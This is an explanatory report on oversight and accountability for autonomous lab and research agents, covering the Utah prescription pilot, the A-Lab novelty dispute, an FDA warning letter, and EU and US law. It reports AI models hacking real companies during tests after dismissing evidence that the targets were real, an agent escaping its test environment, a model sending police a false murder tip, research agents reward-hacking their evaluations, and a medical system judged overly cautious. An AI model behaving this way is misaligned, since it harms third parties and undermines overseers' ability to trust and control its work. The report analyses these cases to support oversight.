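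For about 3% of the recommended renewals, neither doctor was satisfied with the information the system had gathered. A rule that allowed no such cases would keep the pilot in its first phase indefinitely, so the state has to decide which disagreements count as failures. Doctronic grades them with a published scale of medical risk. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

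These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent review. If the doctors saw the system's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could also have raised the rate of agreement. The state could test this by asking some doctors to decide without seeing the recommendation. It could also have pairs of doctors review renewals that other doctors wrote, to find out how often doctors approve each other's renewals and give the 97% a baseline.

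Results from ordinary patients are also weak evidence of how the system handles people who try to trick it. The state reports that outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that fixed blocks prevent the system from supplying controlled drugs. Someone who wants to misuse a laboratory agent will look for unusual requests that make it fail, so a failure rate measured on honest requests doesn't apply to them.

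The system may also change between phases. Doctors thought 31% of its referrals were "overly cautious", and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Patients would then get their medicines more easily, but the extra approvals would come from the cases the system had found most doubtful, and the first phase provides no record of how it handles those on its own. It would be safer to repeat part of the first phase after making the change.

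The pilot has also caused a dispute about who should decide when a system is ready. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension. The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

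Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in its first phase. The state had meanwhile become more ambitious, and by October it also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

A laboratory could copy the three phases for work in which a late correction is still useful. This is usually true of prescription renewals, because a doctor who spots a bad one the next morning can phone the patient. For reactions that could get out of control, the laboratory would need a safeguard other than later review before it moved beyond the first phase.

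### Combining the evidence in a safety case

When a test record alone can't prove that a system is safe, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a specific claim, such as "this agent can run solvent reactions overnight in this room with nobody present". The operator then breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

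For a reactor that must stay below 80 °C, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The materials in the room can't start a serious fire below 80 °C | A chemist's assessment of the worst possible combination | A new reagent on the shelf |
| The agent rarely asks for more than 80 °C | 300 supervised runs without such a request | A new model or kind of reaction |
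| The controller blocks any such request | 3,000 varied attempts to exceed the limit, all blocked | A faulty thermometer |
| Someone responds if the controller fails | Unannounced alarm drills at night | An on-call person who is too far away |

This approach lets separate safeguards support one another. The 300 runs show that the agent makes a dangerous request in at most about 1% of runs, and the 3,000 attempts show that the controller lets through at most about one such request in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a dangerous request gets through in at most one run in 100,000. This combined bound is somewhat less certain than either of the two bounds behind it. Showing the same thing with complete runs would take 300,000 runs. Attempts to exceed the limit are also much easier to repeat than experiments, because a program can send them all night with the heater disconnected.

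Multiplying the agent's and the controller's failure probabilities is valid only if their failures are unrelated. If both use the same thermometer and it reads 20 °C too low, the agent will overheat the reactor and the controller won't stop it. The multiplication would then greatly underestimate the risk. A second thermometer, or a relief valve that works without electricity, strengthens the case for leaving the agent unattended more than another thousand tests of the software.

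Zhu and Cai suggest a useful test of whether a case is complete. They would give an agent wider powers only where evidence shows where its information and instructions came from, that its authority is limited, that failures will be detected, that the system can recover safely, and that people have a suitable degree of control. They call this a rule of thumb, and it doesn't set a passing score. They also argue that a laboratory agent that can run only approved procedures, on equipment with interlocks, may deserve more trust than an agent with a less dangerous job but unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

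Detecting faults may be the hardest part of running a laboratory with nobody in it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) proposes rating robots on adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception and task complexity. It found that most laboratory robots still follow fixed routines, with little ability to perceive problems or handle errors by themselves. One of the future laboratories it describes has only robots inside, while people supervise from elsewhere. A technician walking past would smell a solvent leak or hear a grinding motor. Before an operator removes that person, the safety case should show which sensors will detect the same faults and how the system will respond.

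A safety case can also make a weak argument look thorough. The operator writes it, usually to get permission to go ahead, and it can omit hazards that nobody thought of. Someone with no stake in the project should look for the gaps and have the authority to refuse permission. The operator should also state in advance what would invalidate the case, since this will be harder to agree on after an incident.

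If the case is specific enough, some of the evidence remains valid after a change to the system. With a new model, the operator would have to repeat the 300 supervised runs, but the tests of the controller would still count. A new reagent would require another assessment by the chemist. A reaction that nobody has run before would need supervision at first, however many clean runs the agent had completed on other reactions.

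## Whether an agent's reported results can be trusted

A laboratory can have good evidence that its agent won't start a fire and still get a wrong result from it. A wrong result may do more harm than a ruined sample, because other people act on it. A manufacturer might change a process, or a doctor a treatment, long after the experiment is over.

In most research, one person runs the experiment, another analyses the data and a supervisor reads the draft, so each has a chance to notice a problem before the result is published. Those chances disappear when one system chooses the data, runs the analysis and writes the report. If the system misunderstood the chemistry when it planned the experiment, it will probably misread the results in the same way and then explain them fluently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example in which the developers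 of the chemistry system ChemCrow found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

An agent can also try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Suppose an additive has no effect on yield, but each analysis has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. People do this too, but an agent can run 20 analyses in minutes, and a reader who sees only the report can't tell that it ran the other 19.

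Picking the best of many experiments has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 mixtures all truly yield 100 units, and a laboratory measures each one four times, with a typical random error of 10 units per measurement. The highest average will be about 116 by chance, so an agent that reported it would be claiming a 16% improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring that mixture again would reveal this. The follow-up tests by hand in the GPT-5 campaign are a good reason to take the published $422 a gram more seriously than a figure from the screening plates.

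### What the A-Lab claimed

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

The researchers took their targets from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed, heated and ground the powders. An instrument then fired X-rays at each powder. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which chemists use to identify the crystal.

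Two machine-learning models identified the compounds in each diffraction pattern. Another program checked their answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern best matches the measured one. If the target made up half of the powder or less, the system tried another recipe. The A-Lab therefore ran the experiments, judged whether they had worked and used those judgements to choose the next ones. People wrote the paper, and *Nature*'s reviewers read it.

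### What outside chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised concerns on X soon after the paper appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full re-examination. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 compounds, the 41 plus two that the A-Lab team had made with human help, and concludes that none was new.

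The main problem was that the databases leave out compositional disorder. They describe every compound as perfectly ordered, with each element in its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. If chemists already know the disordered version of a compound, an ordered version counts as new only if somebody shows that its atoms are in fact ordered. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably disordered compounds that were already known.

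For example, in 1995 chemists reported an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel in which magnesium and nickel share positions. The A-Lab's target had the same formula, but magnesium and nickel occupied separate positions. Separating them should raise one X-ray diffraction peak from 33% to 59% of the strength of the strongest peak. The A-Lab's fitted model greatly overestimated that peak, which suggests the two metals were still mixed in its sample.

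In other cases, X-rays alone could hardly have shown whether a material was new. One claimed material was an ordered oxide of lead, antimony and tin, and chemists had described a disordered version in the 1980s. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the two versions have almost identical diffraction patterns.

Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error in the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including the two made with human help:

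| Error | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| A fit too poor to identify the compound or its purity | 18 |
| A fit to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that chemists had already reported | 3 |

Some samples had several of these errors, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

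Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level". The A-Lab paper's supplement helps explain why. Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, but the campaign's targets spanned 33 elements. Training also rewarded the program for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns, but a close match doesn't prove that the compound is there. A different structure may fit just as well, and a model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better whether or not it is right.

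### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about rough fits, but it doesn't address whether the compounds were new.

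*Nature* published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. Their manual re-analysis of the patterns, which reviewers checked, supported the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four. The 36 supported compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues tabulated.

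The two sides still disagree about what counts as a success. In the amended paper, Szymanski and colleagues say that they can fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, but they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those powders known materials. The amended paper is good evidence that robots and software can often make a compound with the intended formula, but it doesn't establish that any of the compounds was a discovery.

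Corrections also spread slowly. The copy of the paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, has an amended abstract, but the summary line beneath it still includes "41 novel compounds". An agent that searches the literature before planning an experiment could easily pick up the old claim.

### Records that would have exposed the problem sooner

Leeman and colleagues had to recover the X-ray data from published graphs. Their software read the measurement dots poorly, so they reconstructed each pattern by adding the A-Lab's fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and measurement. They also had to estimate the peak shapes because they lacked the instrument's settings. They acknowledge that the reconstructed data were poorer than the original. With the original files, they could have started refitting the patterns on the day the A-Lab paper appeared.

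| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Definitions of "new" and "success", fixed before the campaign | New to the platform, with disordered versions counted |
| Raw X-ray files and instrument settings | Whether another chemist's fit gave the same answer |
| Fits to known and disordered compounds beside each fit to the target | That a known material often explained the pattern |
| Tests of the refinement program on varied, difficult samples | How often it misidentified a compound |
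| A comparison of the targets with the training data | The compound that had leaked in |

Some of this was public from the start. The supplement described the refinement program's small test, and the paper mentioned that the team had switched to disordered structures when it suspected that disorder explained a poor fit. Publishing more records therefore helps only if somebody has the time and expertise to read them. The fits to rival explanations would probably have helped most, because producing them would have required the team to compare its claim with the obvious alternative before publication.

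The number of successes reported from an experiment can depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. They counted a success only when the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three targets met that standard. Including known compounds raises the total to six, and including the ten targets that formed a disordered relative of a predicted structure raises it to 16.

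Careful people also find it hard to check whether a result is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues learned only from a later, more thorough search that three compounds they had made were already in the literature. One was in the standard catalogue of known crystals, but the Materials Project, one of the three databases they drew on, still labelled it "theoretical". The A-Lab team had relied on the same label to choose its targets. A report should therefore say where someone looked for earlier work, not just that they found none.

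### Research done entirely on computers

Systems that do all their research on a computer have problems much like the A-Lab's. A test can be too easy or too narrow, like the three mixtures. Test data can leak into the training material, so that a good score reflects memory. A system can improve a number, such as the closeness of a fit, without achieving what the number is supposed to measure, or it can run many attempts and report only the best. Ding and colleagues add weak comparisons, runs that nobody can reproduce and invented citations.

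An agent may also game its evaluation. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 38 tasks. Without being told to, the models did this in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrower programming tasks.

A finished paper can look equally convincing whether or not any of this has happened, so a reviewer needs to see the work behind it. Ding and colleagues checked what 24 working research systems had made public:

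| What the developers disclosed | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method of checking that results were new | 38% |

A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and rerunning the program with the same seed can often reproduce them. An execution trace is a step-by-step record of what the system did. A reviewer with neither can read the code but can't tell which of its many possible runs produced the result, or how many others the developers discarded.

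Nine of the 24 systems ran in a closed loop, and in seven of those the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun. One system's developers claimed a stronger check without outside confirmation, and the only system with external validation was built before language-model agents existed. Most of the 24 do AI research rather than chemistry or biology, so these shares are only a rough guide to physical laboratories. The figure for novelty checks is less certain than the figure for code because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks.

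Laboratories have an advantage because a robot's experiment has to work in the physical world, but this protects the result only if someone interprets the measurement correctly. The A-Lab produced real powders, and the mistake was in identifying them.

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, argue that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. As of July 2026, they knew of no confirmed case in which an agent had made a new discovery and verified it experimentally without help. They also mention a celebrated AI result that a human laboratory had already worked out but not yet published, so a literature search could not have revealed that the mechanism was already known.

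### Keeping the test away from the agent

The simplest protection is to have someone other than the agent decide what counts as success, and to store the scoring program and the correct answers where the agent can't read or change them.

Laboratory staff could add samples to the queue without telling the agent what they contain. The A-Lab's operators could have made some well-known disordered compounds and labelled them as new targets. If the software had identified them as new, the operators would have learned before the campaign began that it could mistake known disordered compounds for discoveries. A few dozen such samples would also have let them estimate its error rate for identification.

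Operators often measure only the errors that are easy to count. Szymanski and colleagues report that about 3.9% of 2,455 samples ran into an exception over 18 months. All of these were mechanical or communication faults, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. A misread X-ray pattern didn't count as an exception, because the system kept running.

The missing error rate matters a great deal when real discoveries are rare. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 predicted compounds and nine form as new, ordered materials, which is close to the share that Di Gianluca and colleagues found. Suppose the software recognises all nine but wrongly reports a discovery for 10% of the other 91. It will report about 18 discoveries, and about half of them will be false, even though it classified about 91% of the samples correctly.

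The same laboratory should publish an error rate for each step, including weighing, heating, measurement, identification and the search for earlier reports, because one overall rate would not show which step needs fixing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends separate counts of attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds. The A-Lab paper partly does this by reporting that 30% of the 353 recipes the laboratory tried produced their target, as well as the more favourable figure of 63% of targets eventually made.

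### Recomputing and repeating results

In an independent recomputation, someone else repeats the analysis from the raw data, preferably with different software. Leeman and colleagues did this for the A-Lab without any lab work. The Toronto dye team checked its agent's ranking in a similar way.

Recomputation can't reveal that an agent chose its analysis to suit the data, since the second analyst may make the same choice and get the same answer. To help catch this, the operator can set aside some measurements before the agent starts, keep them out of its reach, and test the finished claim on them. If an additive seemed to raise the yield only because the agent tried 20 analyses, it will probably show no effect in the held-back data. This test is reliable only once, because an agent that sees the score and tries again can start fitting the held-back data too.

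A second kind of measurement can catch mistakes that no analysis of the first could reveal. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* treats this as a main lesson of the A-Lab. The second measurement has to be able to detect the suspected mistake. Several chemical societies ask for evidence of a new material's composition as well as its structure. Composition data would show whether an ingredient had evaporated in the furnace, but the overall amounts of tin and antimony can't show whether the two elements occupy separate positions. In an impure powder, the measured composition is also an average over everything present.

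Replication, in which another laboratory makes the material or runs the test again, can reveal a contaminated bottle, a badly calibrated furnace or a step that nobody wrote down. It might not have caught the A-Lab's errors, because a second laboratory that followed the same recipe and used the same software would probably have made the same powder and misidentified it in the same way.

Suppose a second laboratory repeats all 18 discoveries reported in the earlier example. If its errors are unrelated to the first laboratory's, it will confirm the nine real discoveries and about one of the nine false ones, so roughly 90% of the confirmed discoveries will be real. If it uses the same flawed software, it may confirm all 18. The replicating laboratory should therefore use its own method of analysis and, where possible, its own batch of ingredients.

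### What a report should include

Ding and colleagues propose that reviewers should be able to inspect a system's code, seeds and traces, its rule for selecting results, its method of checking novelty and the points at which people intervened. For a physical laboratory, a useful report would also include:

- the goal and measure of success before the first experiment, with any later changes
- every experiment attempted, including failures and runs that staff discarded
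- raw instrument files, with settings and calibration records
- the versions of the model, prompts and software, and the dates of any updates
- batch numbers for the ingredients and the results of control samples

Without the record of human help, a reader of the GPT-5 campaign's results would give the model too much credit.

Traces are particularly important when the agent uses a language model. Vendors change and withdraw hosted models, so another laboratory may be unable to rerun the agent even with the same prompts. With a trace, it can still read what the agent did and repeat the experiments. The control software should record the trace as the work happens, because a log the agent writes afterwards is only another part of its report. A summary from the agent can still help people find their way through thousands of steps. Traces also matter when someone has to establish who was at fault.

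Complete records can't always be public. A company may want to protect a recipe, and publishing the procedure for growing a pathogen could help someone misuse it. An independent reviewer could inspect the records in confidence and publish only whether they support the result.

### Replicating only what matters

One objection to relying on replication is that it is slow and expensive. An autonomous laboratory may produce more results in a month than other laboratories could repeat in a year, and few scientists build careers on repeating other people's experiments. Waiting for a second laboratory to confirm every result would remove most of the benefit of automation.

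This is a good objection to replicating everything, but it hardly applies to recomputation, which needs raw data and a competent analyst but no new experiments. Automated checks can cover every result, and a person can examine a random sample plus the most surprising claims. Repeating only the apparent successes can also be quick. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, so it could have repeated all 41 claimed successes in two days. That would have tested whether the recipes worked reliably, though not whether the software had identified the products correctly.

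Laboratories can then reserve outside replication for results that a critical decision depends on, such as a new manufacturing condition for an injected drug, a cut-off that decides whether a patient's test is positive, or a measurement that sets the safe temperature for a reactor. In these cases, the harm from a wrong result would far outweigh the expense of using a second laboratory. A promising dye recipe that only determines the next day's experiments doesn't need outside replication.

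When a result is reported, nobody may know whether it will become critical. Another organisation may use a minor measurement years later for a purpose the first laboratory never considered. The laboratory should therefore label each result to show whether anyone has recomputed or replicated it, and keep enough of the sample and raw data for someone to do so later. Anyone who wants to use an unreplicated result in a critical decision should have it replicated first, even if it is old and widely cited.

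## Who answers when an experiment or decision goes wrong

Accountability for an agent's mistakes is easiest to assign when only one company is involved. In April 2026, the FDA dealt with a case in which one company had run the agents, made the drugs and skipped the checks.

### A drug company that relied on its agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators visited in October 2025, they found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and learned that the company released its products without testing them for harmful microbes. Purolea told the investigators it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. FDA issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April.

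The agents had written Purolea's drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which tell staff how to make each batch. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a US drug manufacturer's quality control unit must approve or reject documents like these. The FDA found that Purolea had broken this rule by not checking whether the agents' documents were accurate and met the legal standards. The quality unit had also failed to review batch records before the company released its drugs.

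Purolea had also shipped drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes what it should. According to the FDA, when investigators pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent had never told it. The FDA still treated the missing validation as a violation of another rule, 21 CFR 211.100.

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter to Purolea as the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. The agency applied existing rules and didn't tell Purolea to stop using AI. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency is against the technology. Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again, an authorised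 person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for drug manufacturing.

That condition will help only if the reviewer knows the rules. Someone who had never heard of process validation could have read every page the agents wrote without noticing that it was missing. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong numbers, so a reviewer needs a list of requirements from a source other than the agent. The FDA also advised the company to have a qualified consultant audit its whole operation.

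The FDA's letter places no duties on whoever built the agents. The agency regards contractors such as testing laboratories as extensions of the manufacturer, which stays responsible for its drugs regardless of its contracts. The letter doesn't apply this principle to AI vendors, but it would be odd if a manufacturer could avoid responsibility by using software when it can't by hiring a laboratory.

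### Tests that reached real companies

Responsibility is much harder to assign when several organisations contributed to the harm. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered outside companies' computer systems during a security test. The developers were testing how capable the models were by asking them to break into simulated targets. The tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but they had one, and the models reached real targets. All three developers were using test environments from the same contractor, Irregular.

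| Developer | Disclosure | Organisations entered | Developer's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, after reviewing its own records | Three, with a further incident disclosed later | Mostly an operational failure |
| Meta | 5 August | One | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September, after a newspaper report | Three | The model stopped itself, so its safety training worked |

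A spokesperson for Irregular, the contractor, acknowledged a problem on its side, saying that "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It acknowledged that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had also told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack.

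A developer might tell a laboratory's AI agent that it is practising on a simulated reactor when a contractor has left the software connected to a real one. If an accident followed, the contractor would have contributed by making the wrong connection, the developer by giving the agent false information, and the laboratory by letting the test begin without checking either. The agent would also have contributed if it had ignored signs that the reactor was real.

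### Working out the model's share

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

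To test this, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and edited the evidence given to them. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour didn't change much when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when they added signs that nobody had authorised it. So clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm, but not all of it.

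Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened without a particular person's mistake. Rerunning a model is a rough way to answer that question for software, but outside victims and contractors usually can't do it. The answer may also depend on the model. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

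The reruns also cast doubt on the possible defence that a model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. A third Anthropic model had done this originally, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so the first result may have been luck. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the company didn't consider the behaviour a sign of misalignment. Without similar reruns, outsiders can't tell how reliably Gemini would stop.

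A separate test gives another reason not to blame the connection error for everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's breach of the software company Hugging Face, in which an agent escaped its test environment by itself.

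### Telling the people affected

People can't complain about an incident they don't know about. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions, some of which dated back to April. They learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic had kept records of its tests and decided to search them. That search covered about 141,000 runs but missed some with internet access, and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

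The public can find out even later. Google confirmed its May incidents four months afterwards, once *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. It had told the three organisations, but thought it didn't need to announce the incidents publicly because its safeguards had worked. Meta did announce its incident, in a statement that *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls "very brief and vague".

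Leaving this decision to the developer is a problem because the developer has the most to lose from publicity. In October, after Anthropic disclosed further incidents, the US government told AI companies to notify those affected by their models and to remedy the incidents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The outlet describes this both as an appeal and as an obligation, so its legal force isn't clear. In one of the incidents, a Claude model had sent the police a false tip about a murder. A person who matched the description could have been harmed by the tip without ever having used an AI system.

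### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers and operators, and the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in many medical devices and AI used for certain purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and deciding which emergency patients need help first.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and build it to keep logs automatically. Under Article 14, the developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the operator must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority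 and support to do it.

Most of these duties haven't started. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI used for listed purposes now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

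The amendment also softens an existing duty on developers and operators. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support this. The change makes compliance easier for small companies but gives reviewers weaker grounds to ask for proper training.

Even after 2028, most laboratory agents probably won't be high-risk. An AI system in a regulated product can become high-risk if it is a safety component, but the Omnibus limits that term to systems whose developer intends them to protect people or property. It excludes systems meant only to automate work or improve performance. An agent that searches for a better recipe would therefore not count as a safety component, but an AI system sold to detect an overheating reactor could.

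As a result, much depends on what the developer says its product is for. If a laboratory used an ordinary scheduling agent as its only protection against mixing two dangerous chemicals, people's safety would depend on the agent, although its developer never intended that. Article 25 covers part of this problem. An operator that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties, though a laboratory could make such a change without realising it.

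### The exemption for research

Article 2(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems and models made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this exemption is narrow because it covers only systems built specifically for research. Recital 25, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, supports that reading because it keeps any other AI system within the Act even if somebody uses it for research.

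A European laboratory could probably claim the exemption for a system designed for experiments, like AutoDNA. OpenAI couldn't claim it for GPT-5, which people use for many purposes. If a laboratory built a research agent around GPT-5, the agent might be exempt while OpenAI kept its duties for the model, including telling companies that build on it what it can and can't do.

The exemption gets harder to apply as research gets closer to patients. If a hospital started using AutoDNA's genetic test to diagnose people, research would no longer be its only purpose. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes less obvious cases, in which a test on clinical data may count as real-world testing. It also warns that companies might try to avoid the rules by running a system abroad or splitting a model across several systems.

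The exemption only partly explains the lack of rules on autonomous laboratories. If it were removed, most laboratory agents would come under the Act but would not be high-risk, so their operators would still have no duty under Articles 14 or 26 to provide human oversight or keep logs. Laws on workplace safety, chemicals and dangerous organisms apply with or without the exemption. They can require a laboratory to prevent a fire, but may not require it to record why an agent raised the temperature.

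### Compensation for people who are injured

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

Proving a defect inside an AI model could be almost impossible for a patient, so the Directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. The developer of a model may be liable alongside the company that built it into a product. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

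A reviewer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective agent recommends a lethal dose and a doctor approves it, the manufacturer may have to compensate the family in full, then try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to remove its liability to the victim.

Many laboratory losses fall outside the Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. A technician burned in a reactor fire could claim for the injury, but the laboratory couldn't claim for the reactor, and a manufacturer couldn't claim for money it lost by relying on a false result. Those businesses would have to seek compensation through their contracts and national law. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026)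 advises companies that buy AI models to ask how the contracts divide responsibility and liability, including who must reimburse whom.

The European Commission also proposed a law to help people sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims who blame the operator's poor supervision rather than a defective product therefore depend mostly on national law.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and only for high-risk systems, but claims and corrections can come much later. A person can usually bring a product liability claim up to ten years after the product went on the market, or up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. *Nature*'s correction of the A-Lab paper took more than two years. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would comply with the Act but have nothing to show what its agent had done.

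### State laws in the United States

California and New York have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but requires reports within 72 hours.

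California's law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor. It also does little about ordinary laboratory accidents. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that ruined a year's samples wouldn't qualify. A break-in that injured nobody, like the ones at Irregular's clients, might not qualify either.

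New York City has gone further with hiring. Employers there can't use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. A similar rule for laboratories could require an outside auditor to check how often the safety controls block dangerous requests and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. The public would learn more from this audit than from a developer's general safety plan, because the audit would cover the agent, the equipment and the staff together.

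### Who should carry the loss

The law leaves a lot of room for argument about who should pay, and each candidate has some control that the others lack.

The case for holding the person who approved the experiment responsible is that they had the last chance to refuse it. Tobias and Wahab call for "ultimate human accountability" in autonomous laboratories. They also note that patent laws recognise only human inventors. A scientist who wants credit for an agent's discoveries can hardly deny any responsibility for the agent's accidents. But few scientists could pay for a burned-down building, and if they were careless at work, their employer would usually have to pay the victims anyway.

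Holding the operator responsible is more practical. The operator decides which materials are stocked, who works at night and which limits the equipment enforces, and it can buy insurance. Victims can also identify the operator easily, but they may never learn which model it used. The FDA took this approach with Purolea. However, an operator that rents a model cannot inspect or control it.

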